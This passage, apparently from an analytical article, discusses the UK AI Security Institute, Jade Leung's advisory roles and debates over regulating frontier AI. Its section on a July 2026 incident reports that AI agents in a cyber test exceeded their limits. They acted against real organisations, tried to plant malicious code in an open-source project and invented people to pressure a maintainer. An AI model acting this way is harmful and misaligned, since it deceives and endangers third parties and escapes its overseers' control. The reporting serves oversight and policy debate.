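People inside AISI reply that a government has to understand AI before it can have any say over it. Leung told TIME that there weren't really any legitimate sources for such decisions "aside from governments". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) makes the related argument that technical credibility like AISI's will do more to govern frontier AI than competition will.

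Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and report back. Other governments have taken an interest too. Leung met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the next year.

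But fixing a weak safeguard improves a company's product, so companies had good reason to cooperate in these cases. The cases don't show what would happen if AISI found something that called for cancelling a release. In their reply, the insiders explain convincingly why a government needs its own testers, but they give no reason why those testers shouldn't also have legal powers. In May 2026, Leung told the New York Times that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments".

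### The July 2026 incident

Two months later, AISI's own precautions turned out to have fallen behind. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet for about three days. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

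The agents were trying to solve a cyber challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent did something outside the test's limits. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on an alert human.

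By these numbers, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This does not show how often the model misbehaves in general, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent broke out of its test environment.

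AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so mistakes in the set-up do not fully explain their behaviour. The institute could not establish when an agent knew it was dealing with real people. Its account does not single out any member of staff.

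Critics thought the risk should have been obvious. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that a similar incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face had already shown that models might attack real organisations. Martin argued on his Substack that AISI was responsible because it ran the operation, but praised its candour. The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues had also warned that testing itself could cause harm. It advised testers to set up safety protocols and to tightly control and monitor a risky model's network access. AISI had left internet access open for this test, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agents had acted.

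AISI now requires a positive reason for giving a model internet access. It said it would add finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. It also planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In an October update on its test security, AISI still listed work to do.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, urged anyone who tests models with hacking skills to disconnect them from the internet by default, and called for an international body to record failures of containment. But disconnection makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model that can't do so during a test may seem less dangerous than it is.

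AISI's later work suggests that testers can avoid some of this trade-off. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers can therefore catch at least some of this behaviour without putting strangers at risk. But a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it, so a model that behaves well there could still misbehave on the real internet.

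## Advising the prime minister, 2025 to 2026

During her last year as AISI's chief technology officer, Leung also advised the prime minister on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced her appointment on 15 August 2025 in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She split her time between the institute and Number 10, the prime minister's office.

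The department gave her the job of helping Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. The term commonly refers to AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She reported directly to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and to the technology secretary, who was Peter Kyle when she started and Liz Kendall by the following spring.

Leung replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Clifford had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to raise growth and improve public services. The Stack's *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down* reported that many people wondered what would happen to the plan without him. His official remit was mostly to grow the AI industry, attract talent and get more people to use AI. It also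 made him a sort of ambassador to the leading AI companies.

Leung's remit gave more prominence to preparing for AI's effects, but the department still tied the post to economic growth. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser* noted that she arrived just as the government was moving from planning to delivery. She therefore presumably inherited much of Clifford's programme. UKTN quoted Clifford, her predecessor, praising her as "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

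Starmer was prime minister for about eleven of Leung's thirteen months as adviser. Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026 and within days created an AI Taskforce and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet. Burnham had at first seemed less interested in AI than Starmer. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought Burnham's difficulty would be balancing domestic priorities against a harsher international climate.

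### What can be traced to Leung

In a September 2026 notice about Leung's departure, the Cabinet Office said she had helped to shape the government's approach to advanced AI and had supported work on public services, national security and economic growth. Burnham said in the same notice that Britain was "better prepared" thanks to her. Neither named a decision that her advice changed, and people tend to be generous when someone leaves. Advice to a prime minister usually stays private, though, so an adviser can have a lot of influence without any public record of it.

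In the same notice, Narayan credited her with "securing" an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones around the country.

Britain and Ukraine signed their deal on 24 August 2026, when Burnham was in Kyiv for Ukraine's Independence Day. It gives Britain access to Ukraine's AI Avengers Labs, which hold a large amount of battlefield data for training military AI systems, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK gains access to Ukraine's AI battlefield data* (2026). The British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* describes the deal as a way to combine British scientists, engineers and companies with Ukrainian experience and data. The two leaders recorded it in a *Joint Declaration of Intent*, so it appears to be a political commitment rather than a treaty.

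Leung was Burnham's adviser at the time and quite plausibly worked on the deal. But Narayan did not say what "securing" it involved, which could have been anything from suggesting the idea to negotiating the text.

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government tries to speed up planning permission and electricity connections for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Narayan's praise is too generous here if taken literally. The zones came from Clifford's action plan, and ministers named the first one, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025, seven months before Leung became adviser. The government named more while she was in the post, and she may have helped to choose them or get them started.

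Leung said very little in public about national policy while she was adviser. The government's notices of her appointment and departure do not quote her. In May 2026 she told the New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night. This is probably her closest remark to a policy statement, though it includes no proposed solution. She took her clearest position on legislation earlier, in November 2024, when she and Ilott welcomed the plan to put AISI on a legal footing. It is not known whether she pressed either prime minister to carry it out.

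### The AI Taskforce and Leung's new posts

The government launched the AI Taskforce on 24 July 2026. *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the taskforce will direct the national AI strategy and put it into practice, including by getting the public sector to use AI. Ministers wanted to copy the Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit that obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and had a direct line to the prime minister. They appointed Patrick Vallance, who had spearheaded that unit, as chair.

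Vallance reports to Burnham. Narayan leads the AI Taskforce as minister and Ilott as its senior official (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, August 2026). Ilott, a founding director of AISI, had spent the previous year in charge of both AISI and the government's work on AI opportunities, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Leung was therefore not the only official whose work covered both growth and security.

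As part of his reorganisation, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, reported that responsibility for AISI would pass to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, who can act on its warnings. But it also puts AISI in the same office as the Taskforce, and when ministers launched the Taskforce they said a great deal about growth and public services and almost nothing about safety.

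On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month. She still gives strategic advice on AI safety and security as AISI's Vice-Chair and the Taskforce's Security Advisor, and she has a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution. AISI no longer lists a chief technology officer among its leaders. The Cabinet Office promised that the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course", but the post still appeared empty in early December 2026.

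### AISI's letter to Burnham

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete had himself been a prime minister's AI adviser. Leung did not sign the letter, so it should not be read as stating her views. On 30 November Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, then published it.

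De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, and did not know whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant.

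They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This does not show that the techniques will fail, but AISI had good reason not to assume that they would hold, because its red team had found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested.

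Some of the coverage may have made the letter sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times attributes the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter. But in a transcript published by Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned Burnham at the hearing, those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read out (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

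Burnham told the MPs that cyber attacks were changing too. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. One likely example had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline.

He proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

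- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November that year, and he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

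### Should Britain rely on companies' consent?

It remains unclear how Burnham would make a company follow his guardrails. The government wants AI companies to help the economy grow, and AISI needs their permission to test their models, so the government may not be able to also restrain those companies.

Ministers have some good reasons to prefer cooperation. Most of the leading developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could keep its model out of Britain. The US government can also block access. Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, and no British testing law could have prevented the cutoff.

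AISI also reports that cooperating companies give it privileged access to their development methods, which helps it support their decisions about safety. Its findings have given Britain some influence abroad. In April 2026 Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She planned to work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and others. If companies saw a law as hostile, AISI might lose some of the goodwill behind these results.

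In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October, Narayan (2026) argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan is right that expert institutions are needed, but his example supports binding rules at least as well, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has no legal right to examine a model.

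That gap mattered in September 2026, if the Financial Times was right that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the newspaper's report in the Commons. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos in April, so a company that cooperates over one model may not do so over the next.

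Byrne pressed Burnham on a similar problem at the November hearing. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept the four principles. Burnham replied that even some people in the industry were worried by the pace and thought intervention was needed. They may well be sincere, but we can't tell from this what a company would do if an inspector asked to see something valuable or embarrassing. Burnham suggested that independent experts might even work inside the labs, but without a law, each lab would decide whether to let them in.

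Others want much stricter limits. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, argues that the country must prepare in case even the creators of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them. Britain could not impose such a ban alone, because the companies it would affect most are in the United States and China.

MPs have also questioned how accountable the government's advisers and testers are to the public. Clifford took a job at Anthropic after leaving Number 10, and in September 2026 he resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes a select committee chair as saying that "questions remain". The concern did not involve Leung. The same day,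 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet. A law formally establishing AISI could also give it clearer duties to Parliament.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In early December 2026 Britain still relied on companies to give the government access to their models voluntarily. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which commits it to very little. On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models, but he announced no bill to regulate frontier developers.

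He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. It should help targets of AI-assisted attacks defend themselves, but it would not require AI developers to submit models for testing.

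The case for a narrow law seems stronger. It would require companies to let AISI test their most capable models before release and to report serious incidents. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and the duty would matter when a company refused. A developer might still keep a model out of Britain, but the European Union already has powers of this kind over a much larger market, so a modest British law would probably give developers little extra reason to leave. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Parliament could later make such standards binding, but until it does, companies can ignore them without breaking British law.
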